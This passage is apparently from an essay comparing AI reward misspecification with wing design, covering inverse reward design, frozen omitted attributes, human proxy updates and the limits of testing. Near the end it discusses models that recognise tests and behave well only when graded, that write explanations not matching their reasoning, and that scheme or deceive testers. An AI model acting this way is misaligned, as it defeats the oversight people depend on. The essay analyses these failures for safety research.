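where V is the true reward that an agent would earn in the training environment by optimizing the stated one, and β reflects how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses fields of grass and dirt. The robot loses 1 point for each square it crosses, and the training map contains no lava. Any value for lava would have given the same result on that map, so the stated reward is not evidence that lava is harmless or that it is terrible. On a new map, the direct route crosses five squares, two of them lava, and a detour crosses nine squares, none of them lava.

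| Possible extra cost of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| 1 | −7 | −9 |
| 100 | −205 | −9 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally uses the first row and crosses the lava, while one that prepares for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in small grid worlds, where it helped agents avoid harmful side effects that the designer had overlooked when writing the reward.

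This kind of caution has the same weaknesses as designing a wing or truss for the worst case. If every route on the new map contains something unfamiliar, a robot that plans for the worst case may not move at all. The robot must also be able to represent lava as different from dirt. If its sensors can't distinguish them, its plan doesn't account for lava, and it walks into the lava without taking any precaution. Carlson and Doyle described the same kind of fragility in highly optimized systems.

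An engineer can measure many columns to learn how crooked they usually are, but no instrument measures how much people would mind a robot crossing lava. Unlike a column, though, the robot can stop and ask people.

### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Drela kept the Daedalus wing from twisting by fixing its pitching moment at the original value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze the same remedy for AI, in which the AI must keep every attribute omitted from its proxy at its starting level. If the proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes frozen, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so overoptimization can't happen.

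In their recommender example, which starts with 3 of each attribute, an unrestricted AI drains diversity and well-being and ends with a true utility of 14.1. Holding those two attributes at 3 instead leaves 82 of the 100 resource units for revenue and engagement, which rise to 6.4 each, bringing true utility to 18.8. This is still below the maximum of 20 because diversity and well-being stay at their low starting levels.

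This remedy requires the designer to know what should stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the omitted attributes to be numerous and partly unknown. Other researchers therefore try to limit an AI's effect on the world as a whole. One proposal is to penalize the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the AI.

In the model, only the AI changes the world. If well-being also changed for other reasons, an AI told to keep it at exactly 3 would have an incentive to control everything that affects well-being. Armstrong found the same incentive in a target of exactly 15 widgets. Comparing the actual world with one that has no AI removes some of this incentive, but someone has to predict what the world without AI would be like.

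### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person intervene during the optimization. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. This doesn't guarantee any benefit, because between checks the AI might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy with such an AI is to switch it off immediately.

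They therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for attributes in the proxy. The person should then put the attributes that produce the most utility per unit of resource in the proxy. Close to the current state, a gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true utility.

In the recommender, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. If revenue and engagement are at 4 and diversity and well-being are at 5, revenue and engagement are the right proxy until all four reach 5. If the designers check late and find revenue and engagement at 7 and diversity and well-being at 1, they should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. The guarantee requires the AI to change the world slowly compared with how often people check, and not to interfere with their changes to the proxy.

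Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds all the others fixed. The table shows this procedure for a recommender that starts with too much revenue and too little well-being.

| Round | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
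| 1 | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure converges to the best feasible state under their assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

Neth objects that both remedies require measurements that designers lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. In the table, the designers have to know that well-being is at 2, but they found well-being the hardest attribute to measure. Designers must measure an attribute to hold it fixed, and they must measure true utility itself to calculate sensitivities. The convergence result also relies on Compactness, which excludes any utility function with a worst possible value.

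The objection is decisive when nobody can measure an attribute. Often, though, measurement is possible but too expensive to repeat at every training step. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because large numbers of human judgments cost too much, but a company could still afford some. A survey of users twice a year can't serve as a training reward, but it might show that well-being has fallen and that the proxy needs to change. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing.

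### How testing a wing differs from testing an AI system

To find the weaknesses of the one-point airfoils, Drela only had to calculate drag at other lifts and speeds. A grid of 50 lifts and 50 speeds takes 2,500 calculations and covers the flight range in fine detail. A general-purpose AI system meets situations that differ in far more than two ways, and just 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation produce more than a million combinations. Developers also cannot list every value that might be missing. Drela had no complete list either, but he could recognize a thin spar box.

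Engineers also know a great deal about the physics. Their calculations can be wrong, as when Milholen and Owens found the shock in a different place than they had predicted, but a wind tunnel can reveal the error. No equation gives the true utility of an AI system's behavior, and the ideas people use to judge it can change. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of transparency. When developers train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, they may not distinguish a clear explanation from an accurate one. If the system later learns to write convincing explanations that don't match its reasoning, that distinction becomes crucial, but the original training data doesn't reflect it.

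Spizzirri argues that the trouble starts when people stop revising a statement of values, and that new data may not help if it relies on the old concepts. He accepts that a fixed statement is often good enough for an AI system with a limited task and outside monitoring, such as a program that controls one factory. The comparison with engineering works best for systems like this.

Unlike a wing, an AI model can also change its behavior because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks a grader is present. Testing it in more conditions won't reveal the problem if it recognizes each one as a test, so researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its grader instead.

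Engineers can also apply what they learn from one wing to the next, because the laws of airflow stay the same. Apollo Research used to focus on evaluating existing models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), such evaluations can't show what the next generation of models will do. Apollo now prioritizes studying how trends in training shape behavior.

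### Advantages that AI systems have over airfoils

Some differences favor AI. The program that shaped the Daedalus airfoil had no information about spars or how builders make wings, so Drela had to supply every requirement as a constraint. A language model has learned from a large amount of writing about what people want and why. If someone asks it to reduce hospital costs, it may already have learned that patients should survive. Thorstad's case against expecting catastrophe relies partly on this kind of knowledge.

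Samyani and Jozdien's results on GPT-OSS-20B give some support to this view, since the model improved in fields outside its training. A model can apply a general idea such as honesty to a situation its developers never imagined, whereas an airfoil can do well at a speed the optimizer never considered only if its shape happens to suit that speed.

Spizzirri replies that data about people's choices can't establish what those people value. Someone may prefer one answer to another because of a deep commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. This is a serious problem for a reward model that learns only from comparisons, but it is less serious for a language model, which also learns from text where people give their reasons, argue about them and admit mistakes. Even a model that has learned what people value may not act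 on it, though, especially after training that rewards something else.

Developers also test and revise models, as engineers do with wings. If a new model deceives its testers more often than the previous one did, the developer can hold it back without having identified in advance every value its objective omits. Drela could likewise reject an airfoil without a complete set of constraints.

Tests of this kind can catch serious faults before release, but they can't show how many faults they miss. If a developer responds to a failed test by training the model until it passes, the test becomes part of the objective, and passing it means less. Similarly, once the optimizer had to satisfy Drela's limit on thickness at a single point, meeting that limit no longer indicated a strong wing. Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only as a final check, but this helps only if the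 model can't tell that it is being tested.
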